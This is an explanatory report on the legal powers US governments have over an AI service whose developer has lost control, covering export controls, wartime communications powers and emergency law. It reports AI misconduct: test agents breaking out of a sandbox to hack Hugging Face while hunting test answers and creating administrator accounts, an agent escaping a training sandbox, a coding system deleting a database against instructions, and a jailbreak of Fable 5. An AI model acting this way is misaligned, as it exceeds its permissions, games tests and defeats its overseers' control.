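# What governments can legally do about a working AI service whose developer has lost control

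## What does it mean to lose control of a service that still works?

An AI service is a trained model that a company runs on its own or rented computers and offers to the public, often as a chat assistant. When the service misbehaves, the developer's engineers normally retrain the model, change its instructions or, at worst, switch it off. The developer has lost control when it can no longer reliably steer, correct or stop an AI system it deployed. The service may still work, answering questions and taking payments as usual. This is awkward for governments because, although they have long had powers to recall products, close networks and command companies in an emergency, legislatures wrote many of those powers for things that had broken or hurt someone.

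Researchers use "loss of control" in several senses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the science, uses one of the strictest definitions. It limits the term to scenarios in which nobody controls the AI systems any longer and regaining control would be "extremely costly or impossible". This excludes everyday failures, where a model produces something nobody intended. The report also focuses on active loss of control, in which the system itself undermines oversight, and mostly leaves aside passive loss, in which people rely on AI so heavily that their control weakens. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts both kinds under one heading.

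Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) define loss of control by the failure of oversight in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, written for the research institute RAND. Control is lost when human oversight "fails to adequately constrain" an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. This sets a lower bar for losing control, since oversight need only be inadequate, but it makes the consequences part of the definition. They also found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

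Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the safety organisation Apollo Research reviewed 130 works, found no definition that officials could readily act on, and proposed three degrees of loss of control instead. "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction. They set the line between the first two at about $1.4 billion in economic losses, a figure adapted from a 2011 US government risk assessment. They plotted each scenario by severity and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), but used the same dollar estimate for both. A system that nobody can stop but that has so far caused no economic losses would therefore sit at the bottom of their scale.

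Stix and colleagues also discuss a looser definition from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, under which loss of control means humans losing "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The loss doesn't have to be harmful or permanent. They note that loss of control in this sense has arguably happened already, for instance when a coding system wiped a company's production database against explicit instructions. The Safety Report's definition would exclude that episode because people regained control easily.

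The definition at the top of this section is close to the EU's, except that it concerns loss of control by the developer rather than by humans in general. An order to stop a service has to be addressed to someone, so it matters whether anyone other than the developer can still shut it down. The definition also covers cases where the AI isn't scheming. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) describes a gradual loss during which a model keeps "appearing normal most of the time".

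Experts disagree about whether the severe scenarios will ever occur, but the legal problem arises even in cases far less serious than extinction. Some of the experts the Safety Report surveys think the severe scenarios are implausible, while others take extinction seriously. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) found them only weakly plausible but still supported continued monitoring.

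### The parts of a running service

A service that looks like one thing on a phone screen is a chain of parts, and different people can stop each of them.

| Part | What it is | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers that make up a trained model; whoever holds them and enough computing power can run a copy | Each holder of a copy, by deleting it or locking it away |
| Inference servers | The machines that run the model to produce answers or actions, which is called inference | The developer, through its control software; the host, by cutting the machines off |
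| Host | The cloud or data-centre company on whose machines the service runs | The host itself; in practice also its power and network suppliers |
| Programming interface | The channel through which other companies' software sends requests to the model | The developer, by closing it or cancelling customers' access keys |
| App | The website or phone program that people use | The developer; an app store can also withdraw a phone app from sale |
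| Network | The internet providers and address system that connect users to the service | Internet providers and the registries that manage web addresses |
| User | The person or business at the far end | Each user, by leaving; an employer, for its own staff |

Stopping the service at one row leaves everything above that row intact. If the app disappears, the programming interface can still serve thousands of business customers. If internet providers in one country cut the service off, which is called access blocking, it keeps running for everyone else. Access blocking differs from suspension, which is a temporary and reversible stop to a service or to access to it. Even if every server is switched off, the weights remain on a disk somewhere, and someone could run them again.

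Sometimes the developer also hosts the model, so fewer companies are involved, but often the host is a separate company. Stan (2026), citing a Bloomberg report in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, writes that large models run across data centres around the world designed to have no single point of failure, and that a company may not control all of them. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) includes data centres, networks and power supply among the targets for containing a runaway system, reasoning that no system can operate without them.

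### One example and three cases

In an invented example, a US company offers an assistant with 50 million users. Hosts run it in the United States, Ireland and the United Kingdom. Its answers remain good and it has hurt nobody, but the company's engineers can no longer correct it. When they change its instructions or retrain the model, it behaves as it did before, and they don't know why.

In case A, the developer cannot correct how the system behaves but can still switch the service off, so this is technically the easy case. But the company may not want to do so without legal pressure, because a shutdown would cut off 50 million people and the company's own income over a defect that no customer has noticed.

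In case B, the developer cannot switch the service off, but the companies hosting it can. Perhaps the system has replaced the administrator accounts the developer used to control it. Ordering the developer to shut it down would achieve nothing, so a government would have to order the hosts to do it. Those companies are in three countries and may have done nothing wrong.

Case C is the worst. Copies of the system run on machines that neither the developer nor its known hosts control, some of them abroad. The Safety Report judged in February 2026 that models could not yet reliably complete key steps of copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. In at least one laboratory study, however, a model copied what researchers had told it were its own weights to new servers. A government would be in much the same position if a thief stole the weights and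 ran them, so Case C does not depend on a model being able to copy itself.

All three cases fit the EU wording. Case A clearly doesn't meet the Safety Report's definition, and neither does case B as long as the hosts can shut the service down without great cost. Only case C comes close to meeting it.

### What has actually happened

The best-documented real event is a July 2026 incident at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. According to its technical report, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could find and exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was on sale, and the other was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an isolated set of virtual computers, and switched off some safeguards so that the scores would show the models' full ability.

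The sandbox gave the models access to Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. Agents (instances of a model that act through software tools) had been using it as a message board since May. On 8 July, agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. They were looking for the answers to their test and guessed that these might be on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. They broke in using login credentials that users had exposed publicly and flaws they discovered along the way. By 13 July they had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, taken full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. METR (2026), an evaluation group that investigated the incident with Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, 700 of which joined the attack.

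Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it on its own servers and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI found out on 20 July, when investigators connected the intrusion to odd use of Artifactory credentials that an OpenAI security tool had flagged the day before. The company had earlier chances to find out. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team saw message-board activity in late May. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to the same kind of test, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it.

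Ending it required action on several of the parts in the table. OpenAI stopped the test runs, removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and cut the research environment's outbound connections. By 23 July it had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down, and it had locked away the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference with the research model, and on 29 July it shut down one more saved version that had since turned up. OpenAI controlled its own machines and still needed ten days from the alert on 19 July to find everything and shut it down.

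This was a test that escaped its bounds, not a public service out of control. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or on how its products worked, and it could switch the models off once it knew what they were doing. The news site Transformer called the incident a "textbook case" of loss of control, which is defensible under the EU wording but wrong under the Safety Report's. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot". The 22 administrator accounts make case B easier to picture, since in the same weeks agents also forged administrator credentials and took over a cluster of OpenAI's research machines. The incident supports case C less, because the agents did not leave a copy of the model on Hugging Face's servers, only a small script that fetched commands every five seconds.

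An incident at OpenAI comes closer to the invented assistant, but only on the off switch. On 20 September 2026 an agent in a training run got out of its sandbox and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. According to Stan's account, which draws on OpenAI's incident report, an alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful query and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. A real stop mechanism failed on a running system, but again the system was in training and had no public users.

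Other events resemble the example less. Anthropic and Meta have both reported that their models hacked real systems during tests before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI disclosed that a model broke into a real website because an outside tester, Irregular, had mistakenly left its test environment connected to the internet. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* describes a limited deployment inside OpenAI in which control worked as it should: the company noticed the misbehaviour, paused access, strengthened the model and restored access. When the US government made Anthropic turn off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June 2026, Anthropic had not lost control of them.

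None of these matches the example. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because developers decide for themselves what to disclose. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* covered a further case, about which OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

### Why "still works" matters in law

The July incident had a victim, a break-in and stolen data, any of which gives an official something to act on. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in the incident monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, classes the event as an incident because the models compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure. Many legal powers become available only after an outage, an injury, a breach or a fault. A regulator who examined the invented assistant would find the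 service online, its users unhurt and its data safe. Whether a failure to obey its own developer counts as a fault is an open question under laws that nobody drafted with such a failure in mind.

Newer proposals also rely on harm, though some would apply before it happens. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, would cover systems judged capable of "catastrophic harm", as Stan (2026) reports in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*. The top level of the five-level warning scale in IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* combines ineffective corrective measures with harm at scale. The invented assistant meets only the first of these conditions.

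There is a fair case for leaving such a service alone, because it is useful and has injured no one. But a developer relies on correction when something goes wrong, and here correction has already failed. If the assistant starts giving dangerous advice next month, the company won't be able to fix it, and in cases B and C the company won't be able to stop the assistant either.

Four tests show whether a legal power could help. The first is its trigger, the facts that must exist before anyone may use it. The second is its addressee, the person or company that the order commands. This matters a lot in case B, where the obvious addressee cannot comply. The third is territorial reach, meaning which machines and companies the order binds, since an order that works in Virginia may have no force in Dublin. The fourth is speed and review, meaning how quickly an official can issue the order and who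 can challenge or overturn it afterwards. In July the agents went from running code in a single compartment of one Hugging Face system to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. A power that requires weeks of notice would have come too late to stop any of this, but one that an official can use overnight without court review could also close a service that was never out of control.

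## How did the US government switch off two AI models in June 2026?

On the evening of 12 June 2026, Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, withdrew its two newest models from all customers worldwide because of a letter from the Commerce Department. The models worked and Anthropic could control them. The department relied on export-control law, which exists to keep sensitive goods and know-how away from foreign rivals. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this was the first known use of that law against a particular frontier model.

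### Three days on the market

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both were the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its classifiers (smaller AI systems that check each conversation) blocked requests that looked like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

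Officials had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, and a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the launch, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show new models to the government before releasing them. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, points out that the order expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

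Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud suppliers, found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards (a jailbreak). On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. This chronology comes from *The week that changed AI*, which Herrera and Nolan (2026) wrote for Fortune using accounts from people on several sides. On 12 June officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models.

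Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time. He required Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's copy, reprinted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He also threatened criminal and civil penalties. Both models were offline by 10 pm. Accounts differ on a 90-minute deadline. Herrera and Nolan say it came before the letter, while Spencer Fane describes it as the time Anthropic had to comply.

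The order covered foreign nationals both abroad and inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Americans could legally have kept using both models, but the order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check anyone's nationality in real time. Checking its own users would not have been enough either. Many businesses connect to the models through the programming interface, using tools that their own foreign staff use, and Greenberg Traurig warned that the order could cover this indirect access too. Anthropic could be sure of complying only by cutting off everyone's access to both models. Its older models stayed available.

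### What each side said

David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account the next day. He wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or pull the model, and that the government acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). A senior White House official told Politico that the administration had turned to export controls only as "a last resort", after spending hours pleading with the company to cooperate (quoted in IAPP, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). In the letter, Lutnick cited a different concern, the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models.

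Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, disputed nearly all of this. It said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had not refused to resolve the problem, but a source on the government's side said the company had first answered that it was "not a real issue" (*They screwed us*, 2026).

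The two positions may be closer than they sound, because Anthropic could have declined to withdraw a model over a flaw it thought trivial, and officials could have taken that as a refusal to act. Whether the flaw was trivial matters more. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the one piece of attack code that Fable 5 had produced. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter backing the company. The government has not published its own technical case, so the public evidence favours Anthropic, though the company supplied much of it.

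Officials may also have had other reasons. According to Tom's Hardware, Semafor reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that nobody had raised this in the talks about the jailbreak. The company was also already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call. When members pressed him on who had done the analysis, he named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the department.

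### Eighteen days of negotiation

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington on 15 June. The talks had stalled by the next day, according to Herrera and Nolan, partly because officials reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass. Many security experts think that is impossible for any current model.

Lutnick first eased the restrictions on 26 June. His second letter let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5, including their foreign employees, and extended the same access to Anthropic's foreign employees, because he had found "appropriate safeguards". Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that the restrictions on Fable 5 remained. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available to the public again the next day.

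In return, Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. It also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests than before. It promised the government earlier access to new models, staff for joint work, and computing power for testing.

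Lutnick kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane observes that he set no criteria for doing so and guaranteed no notice, hearing or appeal. Anthropic's customers got no protection, although they had lost a product for 18 days because of letters they never saw.

Other developers appeared to take note. On the day of the second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, at the government's request. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route. A government that can credibly threaten to send such a letter may rarely need to send one, provided the company is able to comply.

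### How a private letter can carry the force of law

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the Commerce Department's main authority over "dual-use" items, meaning civilian products and know-how that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security exercises this authority through the Export Administration Regulations, which require companies to get a licence before they export certain items to certain places or people.

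These rules cover intangible things as well as physical goods. The regulations define "technology" roughly as information needed to develop, produce or use an item. An engineer who emails a controlled chip design to a factory abroad has exported technology.

The information doesn't have to leave the country either. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the regulations treat this as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". The rule exempts lawful permanent residents but covers employees on work visas. As a result, an export order locked some of Anthropic's own employees out of its models.

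The bureau normally changes the rules in public, with time for comment. In urgent cases it can instead write privately to one company to say that a particular transaction now requires a licence. The regulations say that the company "is informed", and the requirement takes effect at once. Such letters are fairly common in the chip trade. They often come before wider public restrictions, according to Brian Egan, a former State Department lawyer, in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The chipmaker Nvidia received one about sales to China as recently as 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Egan considered the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented, since earlier ones had usually concerned particular buyers.

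Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a section of the 2018 Act that lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets it send an "is informed" letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence users in listed countries, including China and Russia.

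Neither ground fits the order well. The second concerns a short list of countries, yet Lutnick restricted every foreign person, including Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent". In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the Act requires for the first ground. Kessler later answered only part of that question, testifying that "is informed" letters do not need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications do.

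### Is using a model the same as exporting it?

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought the government had a "facially plausible" case. He wrote *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) three days after the order, before the letter was public. It distinguishes three things the government might be controlling: the model's weights, its outputs and access to the running model.

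Model weights fit most easily under export controls because they are a file that someone could send abroad. The Biden administration had briefly put some model weights on the control list before the next administration abandoned the rule. But when a customer in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on the servers. A control on weights alone would not have affected ordinary users, but it would have restricted Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the problem.

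Another argument concerns the models' outputs. If the regulations control equipment and software for cyberattacks, and "technology" includes the information needed to develop or use them, then an answer that explains how to build an attack tool might itself be controlled technology. Sending that answer to a foreign user would be an export. Rozenshtein thinks the definition "arguably" covers such answers.

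*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, replies that Lutnick did not do this. He named the two models, not any category of answer, and did not identify the controlled items that the answers would help someone make. The answers did not exist yet, and the bureau has said that potential access to technology does not by itself count as releasing it. In a passage quoted by the Cato Institute, Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel also raise a practical difficulty, because the rules presuppose "discrete transfers of static information between known parties", whereas a model continually writes new answers for strangers.

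The government's case is weakest on access, which is what Lutnick actually restricted. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that using software remotely in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown. The Harvard essay makes the same point from the text of the deemed-export rule, which requires a "release" of technology. A Fable 5 user sees the model's answers but not its weights, design or code.

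The government could reply that access may count as a release because it lets rivals extract the technology bit by bit. They can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. The essay compares this to reverse engineering ordinary software. A skilled programmer can laboriously work back from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs. By the same logic, the possibility of distillation should not turn every chat into a release. Criminal penalties depended on whether access counted as a release.

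Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground". He also questioned whether it was constitutional, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export attorney Loveless (2026) sets out the opposite view, that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that when officials fear a dangerous release, the cautious course is to stop it first and argue about the technical merits afterwards. This is a good reason for the government to have such a power, but it does little to show that Congress has granted it. Rozenshtein concluded that a ban on all foreign access would have to be justified as prevention, on the grounds that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to block dangerous outputs, which the two sides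 disputed.

No court settled the matter before the order ended. Anthropic could apply for a licence, negotiate or challenge the order. The regulations allow an appeal to the under secretary who runs the bureau, but in this case his superior had signed the letter. Suing is also harder than usual, because the 2018 Act exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally rely on when they sue a federal agency. A challenger must argue instead that the department exceeded its powers or breached the Constitution.

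Anthropic obeyed the order and negotiated. It was losing customers quickly, so a deal in 18 days was probably worth more to it than a good legal argument. One of its customers, the legal-technology company Legion, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026). Legion, which has employees in Canada, asked the court to quash the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's statutory authority. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which removed most of what the suit could have won in practice.

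### Would newer rules widen the power?

The Remote Access Security Act would close the gap that the critics describe. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 (Introl, *BIS Export Policy Shift*, 2026), and it was still pending in Congress at the end of June. Its immediate target was cloud rental of advanced chips, which let Chinese companies use hardware they could not buy. But it would give the bureau authority over foreigners' remote access to any item under the export regulations. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that legislators did not think the bureau already had that authority.

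If the bill became law, it would mostly remove the strongest objection to the June order. The government would still have to show that the model was an item under the regulations, and the power would still apply only to foreign users. The bill would therefore give a similar order a stronger legal basis without creating a general power to suspend an AI service.

The bureau's own rule on advanced chips, published in January 2026, is narrower. It relaxed the policy on selling certain chips to China, but the buyer must screen remote users and the applicant must list any who are in China, Russia and several other countries, according to the text in the Federal Register.

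The chip rule regulates remote use by controlling the hardware. This gives the US government some control over the foreign data centres that buy the chips, and so over hosts as well as developers. But licence conditions govern who may get or use the chips, which makes them a poor tool for stopping one particular model immediately.

### The same letter to a developer that has lost control

Lutnick's letter worked only because Anthropic's staff were able to switch the models off and the company chose to obey. For the invented assistant with 50 million users, the outcome depends on whether its developer can still switch it off and is willing to obey.

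In case A, a letter might end the service within hours, as it did in June. But the legal basis would be weaker. Ignoring its developer's corrections doesn't make an assistant useful to a foreign intelligence service, so officials would need other evidence of danger to justify the letter. The developer might also be able to comply without suspending the service. American users lost Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell who they were, and a developer that had verified its users' nationality could lawfully keep serving Americans with a system it could not correct. Worse, the letter might bar foreign engineers from the model while they were trying to regain control of it. Anthropic's foreign staff waited two weeks for an exemption, which at first covered only Mythos 5.

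In case B the letter would have to go to the hosts. An American host could cut off the machines, but it might reply that renting out computers does not make it the exporter of a customer's model, and the bureau's own advisory opinions would support that argument. It would be even harder to get the hosts in Ireland and the United Kingdom to comply. American rules do cover "reexports" of controlled items from one foreign country to another, and a host with a US parent or a need for US chips would probably take a letter seriously, but a host with neither would have less reason to.

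Of the three cases, export law applies most clearly to Case C, in which the weights are copied to a machine abroad. If the weights were controlled, a person who did this without a licence could face prosecution. But export law would also help least in this case, because the copies would already be abroad and whoever was running them would be unlikely to apply for a licence.

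## Can a US president close an AI service with emergency or telecommunications powers?

Export controls restrict only foreigners' access, so a president who wants to close a service for everyone needs a power over the service itself. American law lets presidents shut radio stations and telegraph offices, block dealings in foreign property, direct industrial output and ban software from hostile countries. Almost all of these powers require a war or a foreign threat, and an American assistant that its American developer can no longer control involves neither.

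### A wartime power over wires

The law that comes closest to letting a US president shut down an AI service is section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, headed "War powers of President" in Title 47 of the U.S. Code. Critics call it the internet kill switch. What the president can do under it depends heavily on whether messages travel by radio or by wire.

| Subsection | When the president may use it | Whom or what it covers | What the president may do |
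|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | During a war in which the United States is engaged | Telecommunications carriers | Give essential messages priority |
| (c) | War, threat of war, public peril, disaster or "other national emergency", or to preserve US neutrality | Radio stations and some other transmitting devices | Suspend FCC rules; close a station and remove its equipment; have a department take it over |
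| (d) | A "state or threat of war involving the United States" | Facilities and stations for wire communication | The same, until six months after the threat ends at the latest |

Subsection (c) is easier to trigger. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) points out that the Act defines neither "war" nor "national emergency", so a president could proclaim an AI emergency. But this would give him power only over things like phone masts, satellite links and broadcasters. Closing the masts would stop people calling an ambulance from their mobile phones, while anyone with a cable connection could still use the assistant. The subsection also covers devices that emit electromagnetic radiation, as almost any computer does, but only if they could serve as a navigational aid more than five miles away. Congress was worried in 1951 about enemies using transmitters to navigate.

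Data centres connect to the world mainly by cable, so the relevant provision is subsection (d), which requires the president to proclaim a state or threat of war. If he suspected that a hostile government had sabotaged the assistant, he might do so in good faith, and judges would be reluctant to second-guess him. But the invented company's engineers don't know why their corrections have stopped working, and proclaiming a threat of war over that would be a pretext.

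Subsection (a) has had less attention. Matthew Conaty, a University of Pennsylvania doctoral candidate interviewed in GBH's *How a century old law could be used to assert presidential control* (2025), has written a paper on it. According to an article from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, a president could use it to degrade online platforms or slow the data centres behind them. The article also notes that nobody has a workable definition of the "continuance" of a war. But the subsection covers carriers, and a company that rents out computers usually isn't one. A president could at most tell the carriers serving a data centre to put other traffic first, which might slow the assistant but would not stop it.

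Presidents have used these powers, but never against a computer network. In 1918, Woodrow Wilson took over the country's telephone and telegraph systems under a separate wartime resolution. That authority had lapsed by the Second World War, according to a congressional report written when Congress was considering adding power over wire facilities to section 706. Franklin Roosevelt issued an order on the use and control of radio stations three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor. Congress added the wire power as subsection (d) in January 1942, and Roosevelt issued an order on wire facilities in March. Harry Truman revoked both orders in 1947.

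An order under the section could be fast. It requires no notice or hearing, and a standing executive order delegates the work to the director of the White House science office once the president has issued the proclamation. The compensation rule also favours closure, because the section requires the government to pay an owner "just compensation" for using or controlling a facility, but not for only closing it. The president sets the amount, and an owner who finds it too low gets 75% of it and can sue for the rest.

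Such an owner could still argue that the closure was a taking of property under the Constitution, but the precedents are discouraging. In 1942 the War Production Board, which managed American wartime industry, closed gold mines to free miners and machinery for more urgent work. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958) that the government owed the mines' owners nothing.

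Section 706's penalties are out of date. A company that wilfully disobeys faces a maximum fine of $5,000. A later general statute on criminal fines allows more, but probably too little to deter a company with 50 million users. An executive would probably worry more about the possible year in prison.

### Is a data centre a "facility for wire communication"?

Even in a war, a president could use subsection (d) to close the assistant only if the subsection covered the machines that run it. Congress defined wire communication in the FCC's *Communications Act 1934* (1934) as sending writing, signs, signals, pictures and sounds by wire or cable. The definition includes the "instrumentalities, facilities, apparatus, and services" "incidental to such transmission", and gives receiving, forwarding and delivering messages as examples.

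A government lawyer could make a decent case from this definition, which is deliberately broad and covers services as well as equipment. A user's question travels by cable to a data centre, which receives it and sends back an answer. Without the data centre there would be no exchange.

The host's lawyer would reply that the important part of the service is inference, the computation between receiving the question and sending the answer, and that a data center is no more a station for wire communication than a bank that takes instructions by telephone. Something "incidental" to a transmission helps deliver the message, whereas here the transmission serves the computing. The power to remove a station's "apparatus and equipment" also suggests that Congress had telegraph offices and telephone exchanges in mind.

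The host might also argue that the Act has distinguished telecommunications from "information services" since 1996, and a chat assistant looks much more like the latter. That argument is weaker than it seems, because subsection (d) doesn't use the distinction and Congress left the definition of wire communication broad.

On balance, the host has the better argument about the processors, but the government has the better one about the cables and routers that connect them to the outside world. Closing that network equipment would probably be enough for the president to cut users off, though the assistant would still be running. But a large data centre serves many customers, and closing its connections would cut off all of them.

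Some legislators have assumed that the power extends to modern networks. In a 2010 report on a cybersecurity bill by Joseph Lieberman, Susan Collins and Thomas Carper, the Senate's homeland security committee read section 706 as letting a president take over wire communications and shut down a network. It doubted whether the section allowed milder orders. The bill would have created a more limited power over critical infrastructure, but opponents called that a kill switch too, and the bill failed.

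The three senators tried again in 2011, after the Egyptian government cut off the country's internet. The new version stated that no federal official could shut down the internet, under section 706 or otherwise. It also failed. In 2020 Representative Tulsi Gabbard and Senators Rand Paul, Gary Peters and Ron Wyden sponsored the Unplug the Internet Kill Switch Act, which would have taken away the president's power to shut down communications networks. Congress did not pass that either. The old text therefore remains in force, though the failed bills are poor evidence of what legislators meant in 1942.

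### Emergencies that come from abroad

A president who doesn't want to proclaim a threat of war can declare a national emergency instead. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, he publishes a declaration, names the statutes he intends to use and renews the emergency each year if he wants it to continue. The Act itself grants no powers, but a declaration lets him use emergency powers in other statutes. Congress can end the emergency by joint resolution, though the president can veto it, so JURIST slightly overstates his freedom when it describes his communications powers as free of congressional oversight.

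In these emergencies, presidents most often invoke the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the basis of most American sanctions. It lets a president prohibit the use of property or transactions in it, and these orders bind anyone under US jurisdiction. If IEEPA applied to the invented assistant, the president could forbid American data-centre companies to run it, whether or not its developer cooperated.

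Chief Justice John Roberts set out the conditions in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). The president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes primarily from outside the United States, and a foreign country or foreign national must have an interest in the property.

The property test is easier to meet than it looks, because courts have read "any interest" broadly. Foreign shareholders in the developer might be enough, or a customer in Toronto with a contract for the service. It is less clear how the test would apply to software that nobody controls, because an appeals court ruled in the Tornado Cash case that some self-running programs are not property.

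The foreign-threat test is the main obstacle, because the assistant's fault arose in an American company's model on mostly American machines. Its effects abroad don't make its origin foreign. In the tariff case, the government argued that no court could review a president's declaration of emergency, a point the Court did not need to settle. If the government is right, a president could call the threat foreign and no court could overrule him.

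Another limit on IEEPA matters for anything that produces text. Since 1988 Congress has barred presidents from using the Act to regulate the import or export of "informational materials", such as books, films and artworks. In 1994 it extended this exemption to information in any format. The Act also protects personal communications that do not transfer anything of value.

These limits defeated President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, and WeChat, a Chinese messaging app. He signed orders against both in August 2020, and the Commerce Department then drew up prohibitions for the companies that kept the apps running. App stores were to stop offering both apps, and companies that hosted TikTok or carried its traffic faced later deadlines. These prohibitions were close to what a government would need in case B.

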